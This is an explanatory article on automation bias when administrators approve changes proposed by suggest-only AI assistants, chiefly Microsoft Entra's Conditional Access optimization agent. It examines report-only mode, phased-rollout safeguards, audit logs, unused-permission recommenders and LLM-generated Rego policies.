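# Over-reliance on AI-suggested administrator changes, and how suggest-only assistants lead to misconfiguration

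## What suggest-only assistants do and what automation bias means

A suggest-only assistant is an AI tool that proposes changes but needs a person's approval before they take effect. Microsoft, for example, sells one to administrators of organisations' sign-in systems. It does the tedious work of searching accounts and rules for gaps. Requiring approval gives less protection the more often people approve wrong proposals. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name automation bias.

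An identity administrator decides who can sign in to a company's systems and on what terms. In Microsoft Entra, the sign-in service for organisations on Microsoft's cloud, she might find a new suggestion from the Conditional Access optimization agent. Conditional Access is Entra's set of rules for allowing a sign-in, blocking it or demanding more proof of identity. The agent suggests extending one of these policies to eight accounts it does not yet cover, so that they too need multifactor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity on top of the password. Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* explains that she can read the reasoning in plain language, see a graph of the policy's likely impact and look up the eight accounts. Her job is to review the suggestion and decide whether to click the "Approve suggested changes" button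 at the bottom of the page.

### What administrators control, and how a setting goes wrong

Pressing that button makes an administrator change, which is a change to access, identity, security or infrastructure settings that ordinary users don't have permission to make. For example, security and identity administrators create accounts, assign roles, write sign-in rules, and allow or block outside access to servers and storage.

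A single one of these settings can affect a very large number of people because applications now rely on the identity system to control who gets in, which is why Microsoft calls that system the "control plane" for access. Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?* describes a policy at its simplest as an if-then statement: if a user wants to reach a resource, then the user must complete some action. The "if" part can cover one person and one application, or all users and all applications. In a company with 20,000 accounts, one entry in one field can determine whether a mistake inconveniences a colleague or stops work across the company.

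A misconfiguration is a setting that works as written but not as the organisation intended. No error message appears, because the software has not failed.

Some misconfigurations are over-permissions, which give an account more access than its work requires and so break the principle of least privilege. For example, an assistant might suggest the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole directory, for a support technician who only needs a narrow helpdesk role to reset passwords. The technician can do the job, so nobody complains, but someone who steals the technician's password could use the extra access.

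Others are too tight and lock out legitimate users or administrators. *URGENT* (drau, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a lockout at a ten-person startup. After an attacker hijacked an account, a second administrator required MFA for all users and all applications before anyone had registered a second factor. Every sign-in then failed, including the administrators', so nobody could switch the policy off, and Microsoft's data protection team had to restore access. *MFA Lockout* (Vivas, 2026) reported a similar case six weeks earlier, in which an edit to one policy shut out every administrator and the one account that still worked had no administrative rights. Both cases show that a single policy change can lock out every administrator, although people made these changes themselves and neither report mentions an AI suggestion.

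Guarding against lockouts can lead to over-permission, and guarding against over-permission can lead to lockouts. Microsoft's *Block access example policy* advises administrators to exempt emergency accounts from their policies. These "break-glass" accounts aren't assigned to any particular person, and they let someone get in when the normal administrator accounts fail. But every exemption also weakens the policy's protection. Microsoft says its agent looks for policies with too many exceptions, which leave gaps in coverage, and policies with none, which risk a lockout. A lockout fills the support queue within minutes, whereas over-permission can go unnoticed for years, so an administrator who approves a string of overly permissive suggestions may get no sign that they were wrong.

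### How suggest-only assistants differ from other tools

A chat assistant answers an administrator's questions, such as whether a given policy applies to a given employee, but the administrator must then make any change by hand on the settings page. A suggest-only assistant proposes a ready-made change without being asked. The two categories are starting to overlap, as Microsoft promotes its chat assistant for Entra as a way to take action as well as to investigate.

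Fixed-rule recommenders also make unprompted suggestions, but they follow conditions a developer wrote in advance, such as "flag every administrator account without MFA". The administrator can read the rule and work out when its suggestions will be wrong. When a language model generates the suggestion, it also generates the accompanying explanation, so reading that explanation doesn't help the administrator predict errors in the way that reading a rule does.

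An autonomous agent makes changes itself, and people monitor it. For example, it might disable an account at three in the morning because the account's sign-ins looked suspicious, and the administrator would learn of it from the log.

Engineers have graded automation along these lines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

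Suggest-only assistants fit this scale awkwardly because they have little autonomy in carrying out changes but a good deal in planning them. At the lowest level, where the user is the operator, an agent may propose actions but does not execute them until the user approves, as in the opening case. But the user at that level also does the planning, and the administrator there did none. Software searched the directory, picked the gap and drafted the fix, and she only had to approve or reject it, much like the approver near the top of the scale.

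Microsoft's agent is suggest-only for existing policies, which it changes only with explicit approval. By default, it can also create new policies without approval, but these start in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it.

### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability justifies, and to neglect contrary evidence. Reliability is part of the definition, so accepting nearly everything from a tool that is nearly always right may be sensible. An administrator shows the bias if they stop opening the list of affected accounts because the explanation reads well, and would not notice if the tool got worse.

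Automation bias leads to two sorts of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, defines both. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, either without checking it against other available information or in spite of that information. The administrator in the opening case would make this error if one of the eight accounts were the company's break-glass account and she approved the change even though the company's own records identified it as such. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated tool did not flag it. Microsoft's agent scans for users and applications added in the past 24 hours. Suppose an unprotected account dates from before the company switched the agent on, and the agent never makes a suggestion about it. An administrator who takes the empty list as proof that everyone is covered makes an omission error.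 Requiring her approval for each change does not prevent this, because the agent has not suggested a change for her to review.

Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, which researchers can count. If 10 of 200 suggestions in a year are wrong and an administrator approves 7 of those 10, her over-reliance is 70 per cent, whatever she says about trusting the tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. People may have to rely on a system they distrust.

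*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower measure, which counts over-reliance only when a person first reaches the right decision alone, then sees wrong advice and switches. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it does not fit an administrator's work, because she sees the proposal before forming her own view. Most of the research has the same limitation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure and only 4 showed people the advice from the start (some did both). Participants were novices in 20 of the 22. Percentages from this literature are therefore not reliable estimates for trained administrators with an approve button.

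The opposite failure is under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. Suppose an administrator dismisses two pointless suggestions in a week, then also dismisses a correct one to block legacy authentication (old sign-in methods that cannot ask for a second factor). An attacker can still sign in with just a stolen password. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, call the underlying tendency algorithm aversion. In their survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, people with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards aversion, while people with a little more leaned towards automation bias.

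Under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams failed to follow correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. This rate rose above 10 per cent when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. A remedy that only makes administrators more suspicious could therefore cause as many errors as it prevents.

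Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" implies that the cause is too much trust, and so steers organisations towards training and new procedures when the problem may lie elsewhere. For example, an administrator may approve a wrong suggestion because nothing on her screen could have shown that it was wrong. The term is used here to describe an outcome, without assigning blame.

### From cockpits and control rooms to AI

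The concept comes from industries that automated early. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for about a day. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left operating it.

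Skitka and the NASA psychologist Kathleen Mosier then measured the errors in a laboratory, and published the main experiment with Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that conflicted with the gauges.

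On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges without an aid. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so blind faith does not explain these errors.

Yet the aid helped overall. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it didn't. Their total was 88.67 correct out of 100, against 83.68 without the aid. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers ignore error rates and ask only whether person and machine together do better than the person alone. Skitka's aid passes that test, but the test counts every error as equal. If each error on the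 12 bad events had done twice as much harm as an ordinary miss, the aid would have done more harm than good, and a company-wide lockout does far more than twice as much harm as one gap left open for another day.

Researchers at first studied these errors separately from complacency, the reduced attention of people who supervise automation. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both in terms of attention in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as often happens in an administrator's working day.

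In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They report that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one experiment they cite, with 2,784 participants on a data-labelling task, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

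An administrator's position differs most from that of Skitka's students in the effort needed to check a suggestion. The students could expose a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge that was always right, but she has no such gauge. To find out whether the eight accounts should need MFA, she may have to read sign-in logs or track down whoever set up an account three years ago. The time, skill and access this takes are the suggestion's verification cost. She may also have forty more suggestions waiting, which can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many requests. On the other hand, she is a professional with more than a few seconds to decide, and her job depends on the outcome.

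In the simulator, nothing happened until a student pressed a button, and students stopped about one in three of the wrong directives. For administrators, whether required approval makes the assistant safe likewise depends on what fraction of wrong suggestions they stop, and on how much damage the rest can do before someone notices.

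## How a suggestion becomes a live setting

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which made administrators faster and more accurate in Microsoft's own trial, does most of the work on a suggestion before anyone sees it. Since late 2025 Microsoft has moved two decisions from the agent to the administrator, and some of its pages still describe the old arrangement. In the newest documentation, from mid-2026, the work divides like this:

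| Step | What the agent does unprompted | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Checks policies, new users and new applications every 24 hours | Whether to turn the agent on, and what it should monitor or leave out |
| Suggestion | Drafts a change and an explanation | How much of the evidence to open |
| Change to an existing policy | Nothing before approval | Whether to apply, snooze or dismiss it |
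| New policy | Creates it in report-only mode, if the organisation has allowed this | Whether to create it (otherwise), and whether to turn it on |
| Phased rollout | Proposes groups, monitors sign-ins, pauses if the policy blocks too many | When to start, advance, reverse or finish |
| ServiceNow ticket (optional) | Opens a ticket, and can make the change once someone approves it | Whether to approve the ticket |

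### The daily scan

Once a Security Administrator has turned the agent on, it runs every 24 hours. According to Microsoft, each run starts by checking all of the organisation's Conditional Access policies for gaps and for pairs that could be merged. The agent then compares the results with its earlier suggestions to avoid repeats. One run can cover up to 300 users and 150 applications from the past 24 hours. In December 2025, Microsoft still gave the limits as 150 users and 100 applications.

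The limits matter when many accounts arrive at once. Suppose a company acquires a smaller one and adds 500 accounts on a Monday. One run can cover 300, and by Tuesday's run the other 200 may be more than 24 hours old. Microsoft doesn't say whether the agent carries those 200 over. An administrator can start an extra run by hand, but she first has to realise that the list is incomplete.

Microsoft has since added a check that closes much of this gap for MFA. Microsoft's *Review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* describes an "MFA gap analysis" that covers the whole directory, including older accounts, so it should now find accounts that lacked MFA before the company switched the agent on. If more than 100 users lack coverage, the agent lists a prioritised sample and gives the total. The analysis doesn't yet cover device rules or legacy authentication, so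 an empty list doesn't show that older accounts have those protections.

The agent can also run between daily scans, after someone edits a live policy or turns one on. This feature is in preview, and new customers get it by default while existing ones can opt in. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* gives the minimum gap between these extra runs as six hours in one paragraph and four in another. Four is probably right, because it comes with a minute-by-minute timetable. With either gap, an administrator who approves a change to a live policy can trigger the next run and may have new suggestions to review within minutes.

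Administrators can steer the scan with optional written instructions. In one of Microsoft's examples, an administrator instructs the agent to exclude everyone in the "Break Glass" group from any policy that requires MFA. Administrators can also choose to upload files that describe the organisation's structure and procedures.

Up to ten people can receive a Teams message when a new suggestion appears. If an administrator selects a group and its membership later grows past ten, the whole group stops receiving messages. Its members could easily assume there are no new suggestions.

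### The explanation and the approve button

For the eight accounts without MFA, the administrator first sees only a short description of the suggestion and the details of the policy. She has to open a separate map of the agent's activity to find the eight names and the agent's reasoning. She can also compare the old and new versions of the policy with the changes highlighted. If she selects a point on the impact graph, she sees only a sample of the sign-ins concerned.

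According to Microsoft, the policy details page has an "Apply suggestion" button, and the page that lists what will change has an "Approve suggested changes" button. An administrator who uses "Apply suggestion" can approve the change without opening that list or seeing any account names.

Sometimes an administrator can't open the evidence behind a suggestion. The agent bases some suggestions on alerts from Microsoft Defender, the company's threat-detection product. According to the June text of *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), Security Administrators can go straight to those alerts. Colleagues without that permission can still act on the suggestion, but to verify it they also have to find someone who can look at the alerts.

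If the administrator isn't ready to decide, she can snooze the suggestion, which brings it back after 14 days, or mark it as reviewed without applying it. The agent checks its earlier suggestions to avoid repeats, so it may not make a reviewed suggestion again. Hastily dismissing good advice could therefore leave a gap open for a long time.

When a suggestion adds users to a policy, the agent puts them in a new group and makes the administrator who approved the change the group's owner. Group owners in Entra can normally add and remove members, so that person may keep some control over who the policy covers after changing jobs and losing the administrator role, which would be a small excess permission.

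If the policy is already on, her click changes a live setting, and the eight people could face the new requirement at their next sign-in. The two safeguards Microsoft describes at greatest length are report-only mode and phased rollout. Both apply to new policies, so an edit to a live policy goes through neither.

### Report-only mode and the accounts it cannot test

A new policy takes longer to go live. In late 2025 the agent could by default create one in report-only mode without asking, and several Microsoft pages still describe it that way. According to the newest version of the Microsoft settings page, the agent can't create policies, even in report-only mode, until an administrator changes a setting. The pages are consistent if the older description applies only to organisations that allow automatic creation. Under the new default, a person approves twice, once to create the policy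 and once to turn it on.

Microsoft says report-only mode lets administrators test "most" policies before enabling them. Policies in this mode can still affect users. If a policy requires a compliant device (one that meets the company's security rules), people on Macs, iPhones and Android phones may get repeated requests to choose a certificate, even though the policy isn't in force.

The more serious weakness is that report-only mode records nothing about an account until it signs in. Suppose a policy that requires a compliant device runs in report-only mode for two weeks, and Entra records 30,000 sign-ins, 12 of which the policy would have blocked. The administrator looks into the 12, fixes the devices and turns the policy on. The company's two break-glass accounts last signed in during a test in the spring, so none of the 30,000 sign-ins were theirs. The data show no failures for them,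 as they would if both accounts could pass. If the policy does apply to them and they can't comply, the company will find out when somebody needs them in an emergency.

The same is true of a contractor who signs in once a quarter or an employee on parental leave. A longer trial would eventually include both, but it wouldn't help with a break-glass account, which should be used only in an emergency. The administrator has to sign in with it deliberately or exempt it from the policy, as Microsoft advises.

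Report-only data are also incomplete for people who do sign in, because the mode doesn't demand a second factor and so can't test whether they can supply one. At the ten-person startup where a policy locked out everybody, a trial could have shown that the policy applied to everyone, but the administrator would have had to check their registrations to learn that none of them had registered a second factor.

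Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis of Microsoft's products, reviewed report-only mode, the agent and the other tools for these policies. It found that no single tool covers everything from design to troubleshooting after deployment, so customers have to combine several.

### Phased rollout, then and now

An administrator can turn on a report-only policy for everyone at once or, if it applies to all users, introduce it in five phases. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* explains that the agent builds the plan from groups the organisation already uses in Conditional Access policies, and that it needs at least five such groups. The agent puts the groups with the lowest expected impact first, based on their size, their activity and how earlier policies affected them. The administrator can edit the groups before the rollout starts, and can still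 edit those in later phases until each phase begins.

In December 2025, Microsoft let administrators move a policy through the plan's phases manually or have the agent do it automatically. The agent followed a schedule with a fixed number of days between phases and took the policy's impact into account. With automatic mode, a single approval could therefore take a policy from one small group to the entire company unless someone intervened or the safeguards paused it.

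Microsoft then removed the automatic mode from its instructions. On 8 January 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), it added "deployment" to the list of what administrators control. By February the automatic option had gone from the page, although Microsoft still listed a step in which the "Agent or Administrator" executes the plan. The newest version names only the administrator in that step. The agent now recommends moving on, rolling back or doing nothing, and the administrator makes any change.

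Approving each phase separately gives the administrator several chances to stop a bad policy, where automatic mode might have required one decision. It also gives her more suggestions that she could approve without checking. She can skip the remaining phases at any point by clicking "Mark rollout as complete", which applies the policy to all the groups.

Although phased rollout has become less automated, the agent still acts automatically in a newer feature for passkeys, which are sign-in credentials that resist phishing. Microsoft says that after an administrator reviews the plan and selects "Deploy campaign", the agent creates what the campaign needs and then manages it automatically.

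Microsoft's rollout page gives conflicting accounts of what happens when an administrator presses "Start phased rollout". In the instructions, Microsoft says that the agent creates the new policy in report-only mode. Elsewhere on the page, it says that the new policy is on for the first phase's groups while the original stays in report-only mode. *Optimize Conditional Access Agent in Entra to Fix Security Blind Spots*, an illustrated guide, supports the second account by reproducing what appears to be the product's own text, in which the agent creates the policy "in an enabled state". Starting the rollout therefore almost certainly enforces the policy on real people, but an administrator who relied on the instructions alone might believe she was starting another test.

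### The 10 per cent rule

When Microsoft announced phased rollout, it promised safeguards that pause the process "if unexpected user impact occurs". Under these safeguards, the rollout pauses immediately if the new policy blocks more than 10 per cent of sign-ins during any phase, and the administrator receives a notification with a report on why the sign-ins failed.

Consider a phase with 2,000 sign-ins under a policy that requires a compliant device. Of these, 120 come from a warehouse team whose old tablets can't meet the requirement. The policy blocks all 120:

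120 ÷ 2,000 = 6 per cent

The rule acts only after more than 200 blocked sign-ins, so the rollout continues even though nobody on the warehouse team can sign in. By the rule's measure, the phase is going well, and the agent may even recommend moving to the next one.

The rule counts sign-ins rather than people, so the result also depends on how many times each person tries. Suppose the policy locks all 12 members of the team out of their work, and the 120 blocked sign-ins come from each of them trying ten times. If each had tried 20 times, the policy would have blocked 240 of 2,120 sign-ins, or 11.3 per cent, and the rollout would have paused. If each had phoned the helpdesk after two attempts, it would have blocked 24 of 1,904, or 1.3 per cent.

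The rule is less likely to detect a small team's failures in a larger phase. The 120 failures would make up 12 per cent of a phase with 1,000 sign-ins, enough to pause it, but only 0.6 per cent of one with 20,000. The plan moves from small groups to large ones, so the rule becomes less sensitive to a single team's problems as the rollout goes on.

The agent starts with the groups it predicts the policy will affect least, so a first phase with few problems is weak evidence of how the policy will affect later groups. Microsoft warns that groups with little activity may not produce enough data for a confident pilot. A break-glass account that belongs to none of the chosen groups won't appear in the figures.

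The rule is much better at catching a general failure. A policy that blocked every sign-in, as at the startup, would push failures past 10 per cent almost at once, and if it were still in its first phase, most of the company would be unaffected. Catching a policy that is wrong for only one team takes a person who checks failures by team, or at least answers that team's calls.

Microsoft doesn't make clear whether pausing a rollout restores access for people who can't sign in. In its list of safeguards, it says only that the rollout pauses, which by itself would leave the policy on for the groups it had already reached. In the questions at the end of the page, it says that the rollout stops when the success rate falls below 90 per cent and that the policy returns to report-only mode, which would let the blocked users back in. The second description is more specific, and the two are compatible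 if "paused" refers to the plan and not to the policy. An administrator who gets the notification would still do well to check the policy's state herself.

### Approval through a ticket

Many large organisations record proposed IT changes in software from ServiceNow, where a manager or committee approves each one. In a preview feature, Microsoft's agent can open a ServiceNow change request for every new suggestion. The request contains the type of policy, the users or groups affected and the agent's rationale. The agent then monitors the request and, Microsoft says, "can automatically implement the change" once someone approves it.

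That changes what an approval does. Ordinarily, after a manager approves a change request, an engineer carries it out and may notice that one of the eight accounts is the break-glass account. Automatic implementation doesn't require an engineer. The manager may never open Entra, which has the impact graph and the activity map, and may have to rely solely on the agent's own description.

It is unclear how much this automation covers. The permissions Microsoft lists for the agent's identity let it create report-only policies and read other data, but not edit a live policy. Either the agent makes approved edits under some other authority, or automatic implementation covers less than the description implies. An organisation could find out by approving a harmless request and checking what changes.

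ServiceNow's *Change conflict assessor AI agent* also assists the person who handles such requests. It can check a change request for conflicts with others, and summarise the conflicts and the services affected. Unlike Microsoft's agent, it has no trigger by default, so it starts by itself only if an administrator sets one up. It can do more than advise, because its tools can write a note on the request and change the planned start and end dates, but none of its listed tools can approve the request.

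An organisation that used both products could have one AI write a change request and another summarise its conflicts. The summary would help the manager avoid two clashing changes on the same evening, but not judge whether the eight accounts should need MFA. She could mistake "no conflicts" for an answer to that question.

### Whom the logs name

When a setting turns out to be wrong, investigators need to know who changed it and why. Microsoft says that for this agent's activity, the "Initiated by (actor)" field in Entra's audit log shows the name of the user who started the agent. That person may have had nothing to do with the change. If a colleague switched the agent on in October 2025 and the administrator approved the eight accounts in March, the log could show the colleague's name.

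Other Microsoft pages differ, mainly because they describe agents of different ages. Early installations ran under the account of the person who enabled them. *Voice MFA custom greetings retire February 28* (2026), a digest of changes to the documentation, reports that agents turned on after 17 November 2025 have their own identity instead. Older installations can switch to an agent identity but can't switch back. For agent identities, Microsoft has added a field to the audit log that marks the actor as an agent, so investigators can at least tell software from people.

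Neither arrangement makes clear who approved the change. Entra may carry out an approved edit under the approver's account, which would explain why she becomes the owner of the new group and why the agent needs no permission to edit live policies. In that case, her name should appear in the log. Microsoft doesn't spell this out for the Conditional Access agent, but it does say that final decisions with its Access Review Agent use the reviewer's identity.

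Investigators may find her name elsewhere, for example as owner of the group, in a ServiceNow request or in notes she left on the suggestion. They may have to look quickly, because audit data is kept for only 30 days by default, according to Microsoft's *Use audit logs to troubleshoot Conditional Access policy changes*, unless the organisation sends it to longer-term storage. That is long enough to investigate a lockout, but not an unwise exemption that nobody notices until an annual review. If the company has removed the agent by then, its suggestions and activity records are also gone, while the policies it created or changed remain in force.

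The agent's summary page doesn't record correctly rejected suggestions either. It counts the users and applications that the agent found unprotected and that a suggested policy now protects. Microsoft notes that these figures don't change if nobody applies a suggestion, and it recommends a related dashboard for showing progress to an organisation's leadership. An administrator who spent the month correctly rejecting bad suggestions would have no progress to show on the summary page or the dashboard.

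## How suggested configurations come to be wrong

The Conditional Access agent could do everything in the right order and still suggest the wrong change for the eight accounts without MFA, because the directory doesn't record why an account lacks it. Assistants also go wrong when they treat past use as a guide to future need, when they lose part of a rule's meaning in translating it from plain language into policy, and when they suggest a change that clears a warning without fixing the problem. People make these mistakes too, so an assistant's error rate means little without a human error rate for comparison.

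### Facts the assistant cannot see

Suppose the administrator looks into each of the eight accounts. Two belong to label printers in the warehouse, which sign in automatically and can't respond to an MFA prompt. One belongs to a payroll supplier whose contract requires 60 days' notice of any change to how it signs in. Four belong to a subsidiary that will move to a different directory next month. The last belongs to an ordinary employee whom somebody overlooked.

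The agent is correct that all eight accounts lack MFA. Its suggestion is right for the employee, wrong for the printers and 60 days too early for the supplier. The suggestion is debatable for the subsidiary, because a month is plenty of time for someone to steal a password, but the staff there might have to register a second factor twice.

None of these reasons is in the data the agent reads. The contract is in the legal department's files, the migration is in a project plan, and whoever set up the printers may have explained them in an email years ago. The agent's explanation can therefore support a bad change even if the administrator checks every fact in it and finds them all correct.

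The administrator's written instructions and uploaded files can supply some of this context, but only if somebody writes it down and keeps it up to date. If the migration slips from March to June and nobody edits the file, the agent has a wrong date instead of no date. Outsiders may also influence some of the data an assistant reads.

An experiment with Terraform suggests roughly how much extra information helps. Terraform is a language for describing servers, networks and permissions in text files, which software then uses to build them. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on 458 written requests for cloud infrastructure. They counted an answer as a success only if the code was technically valid and matched a specification of what the user wanted. The model succeeded on 27.1 per cent of the requests without help, and on a little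 over 60 per cent when the researchers supplied structured information about Terraform's settings (62.6 in the paper's abstract, 60.4 in its list of contributions).

Technical validity alone reached 75.3 per cent, but between a sixth and a fifth of the valid files did something other than what the user had asked for. Better information kept improving the code's validity, but the code's match with the user's intent levelled off. This is unsurprising, because a manual that explains what a setting does can't cover what a particular company wants.

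The exact rates are at least a year old, and newer models probably do better. Flaws in such tests also account for some low scores. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the reference answers that came with their benchmark, only 59 per cent completed Terraform's planning step, which works out what changes a file would make without making them. They corrected the benchmark before using it.

### Permissions that look unused

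Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud offer tools that compare the permissions an account holds with the ones it has used, and suggest removing the unused ones. This is a sensible way to pursue least privilege, because permissions pile up as people change jobs and projects end, and administrators don't have time to ask about each one.

The weak point is the observation window, the period of past activity that the recommender examines. Consider an account that a company uses to restore its systems after a disaster. It holds 12 permissions, which let it read backups, decrypt them, create servers and redirect traffic. Every night it uses one of them to check that the backups exist. It uses the other 11 only in a yearly rehearsal. Suppose the window is 90 days:

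| Date | What happens | What the recommender finds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | The yearly rehearsal succeeds | All 12 permissions in use |
| 13 February | The rehearsal drops out of the window | 11 permissions unused |
| 3 March | The administrator approves their removal | Nothing left to suggest |
| March to November | The nightly check keeps working | No errors |
| 14 November | The next rehearsal fails | 11 denied requests |

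The company is lucky to discover the problem this way. If ransomware hits in August, the company will find out during a real recovery, when the people who could restore the permissions may be unable to sign in.

The chance of such a mistake is easy to work out for regular jobs. If a job runs every *T* days and the window covers *W* days, the job's permissions look unused for a fraction (*T* − *W*)/*T* of the time:

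(365 − 90) ÷ 365 = 75 per cent

A recommender that runs on a random day would therefore flag the yearly job's permissions three times out of four. A 400-day window would cover the job even if a rehearsal ran a few weeks late, but it would also leave a lot of stale access in place. Someone who moved from finance to sales in January would appear to need the finance files until February of the following year. If the company never rehearses, no window is long enough, because disasters are unpredictable. Report-only mode has the same problem with break-glass accounts, which are rarely used.

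Bad suggestions to remove unused permissions look the same as good ones. Suppose a tool suggests removing 200 permissions. Nobody needs 196 of them, but four are needed for yearly or emergency work. Each suggestion comes with the same accurate evidence, that the permission was not used in 90 days. The administrator can't find the four by studying the usage data more carefully, because she has to know what the account is for or ask someone who does.

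Past use can also mislead in the other direction. Usage data show what an account did, not what it should have been able to do. If an employee has been browsing salary files every Friday out of curiosity, the recommender registers regular use and doesn't suggest removing the permission. It would do the same if an intruder had been copying files for a month.

These tools can still be useful. A thief who stole the recovery account's credentials could read all the company's backups, so those 11 dormant permissions are a real risk. The recommender can identify that risk, but it has no data on the harm that removing the permissions could cause.

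### From plain language to policy

With some assistants, an administrator describes a rule in a sentence and a language model writes the policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), describes four ways this goes wrong. They studied policies in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, which other programs query to find out whether to allow a request.

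Take a rule of two sentences: "The assigned engineer may restart servers that belong to their own team. Contractors may not restart servers." A faithful translation into Rego looks roughly like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "restart"
    input.resource.type == "server"
    input.subject.id == input.resource.assigned_engineer
    input.subject.team == input.resource.team
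    not deny
}

deny if {
    input.action == "restart"
    input.resource.type == "server"
    input.subject.employment == "contractor"
}
```

A model might instead produce this:

```
allow if {
    input.action == "restart"
    input.resource.type == "server"
    input.subject.role == "engineer"
}
```

The short version reads well and gets the action, kind of machine and job title right, but it contains all four errors. Suppose the company has 40 engineers, six of them contractors.

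**The prohibition is missing.** Nothing in the short version mentions contractors, so all six can restart servers. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy often saw a subtler form of this error. The model writes `default allow := false`, which refuses anything that no rule permits, but adds no rule that explicitly denies contractors. In a file by itself, that line does keep them out. But if another rule lets all engineers restart servers, nothing overrides it to exclude contractors.

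**The code omits a condition.** It doesn't restrict engineers to "their own team," so an engineer on the payments team can restart the website's servers.

**A role has replaced a person.** In the rule, "the assigned engineer" means one named person per server, but the code accepts anyone whose role is "engineer". Together with the missing prohibition and the dropped condition, this lets 40 people restart every server.

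**The policy has no default.** When an accountant asks to restart a server, no rule matches, so Open Policy Agent returns "undefined" instead of "false". A program that treats "undefined" as a refusal would block the restart, but one that blocks only an explicit "false" would allow it.

Software that checks whether a policy compiles finds nothing wrong with any of this.

To measure how often such errors occur, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had Claude, Anthropic's model, translate 372 access rules from an existing collection in two ways. They don't say which version of Claude they used. In the first arm, the model got each rule in a single prompt that asked for Rego code only. In the second, a pipeline split the work into steps. The model first picked out who may do what, to which resource and on what conditions. The pipeline checked those terms against a list of valid ones, had the model write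 the policy, and sent errors back for correction up to three times. A fixed check outside the model looked for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and required a matching condition in the code.

A policy counted as correct if it compiled, followed the rules of a code-style checker, allowed a request that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse. The published percentages work out to these counts:

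| Result | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| No policy produced | 295 | 166 |
| Policy failed at least one check | 20 | 19 |
| Policy passed every check | 57 (15.3%) | 187 (50.3%) |
| Total | 372 | 372 |

The pipeline more than tripled the share of correct policies, but most of the difference comes from the first row, where the model given the single prompt returned no code for four rules in five. That is odd for a recent model translating a short sentence, and the cause may lie in this particular set-up. An empty result is also safer than a wrong policy, because the administrator can see that she has no policy. The two methods produced almost the same number of wrong policies.

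An administrator could trust the pipeline's policies more than the single-prompt ones. On the 77 rules for which both methods produced code, 90.9 per cent of the pipeline's policies passed every check, against 74.0 per cent of the single-prompt policies. Some of the failures were only breaches of coding style.

The errors that matter most for security were concentrated in a few kinds of rule. The single prompt got five of the eight prohibitions wrong, while the pipeline got one wrong. The single prompt also left out the ownership condition in three of five policies about people's own records, and the status condition in four of nine policies that depended on a status such as "pending". The pipeline included all of these conditions. The result shows that prohibitions are a weak spot, but the samples are tiny, and five errors in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to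 86 per cent.

A "correct" policy may still not match what the rule's author intended, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge. The pipeline builds its tests from the model's own interpretation of the rule. If the model misreads "the assigned engineer" as "any engineer", it can write a wrong policy and a test that the policy passes.

Conditional Access policies consist of fixed fields, so a model can't omit the default as it can in Rego, but it can still omit a condition. Suppose the administrator tells an assistant to exempt the warehouse printers "until we replace them". The assistant could exempt the right two accounts but leave out the "until", and the exemption would then remain in place after the printers were replaced.

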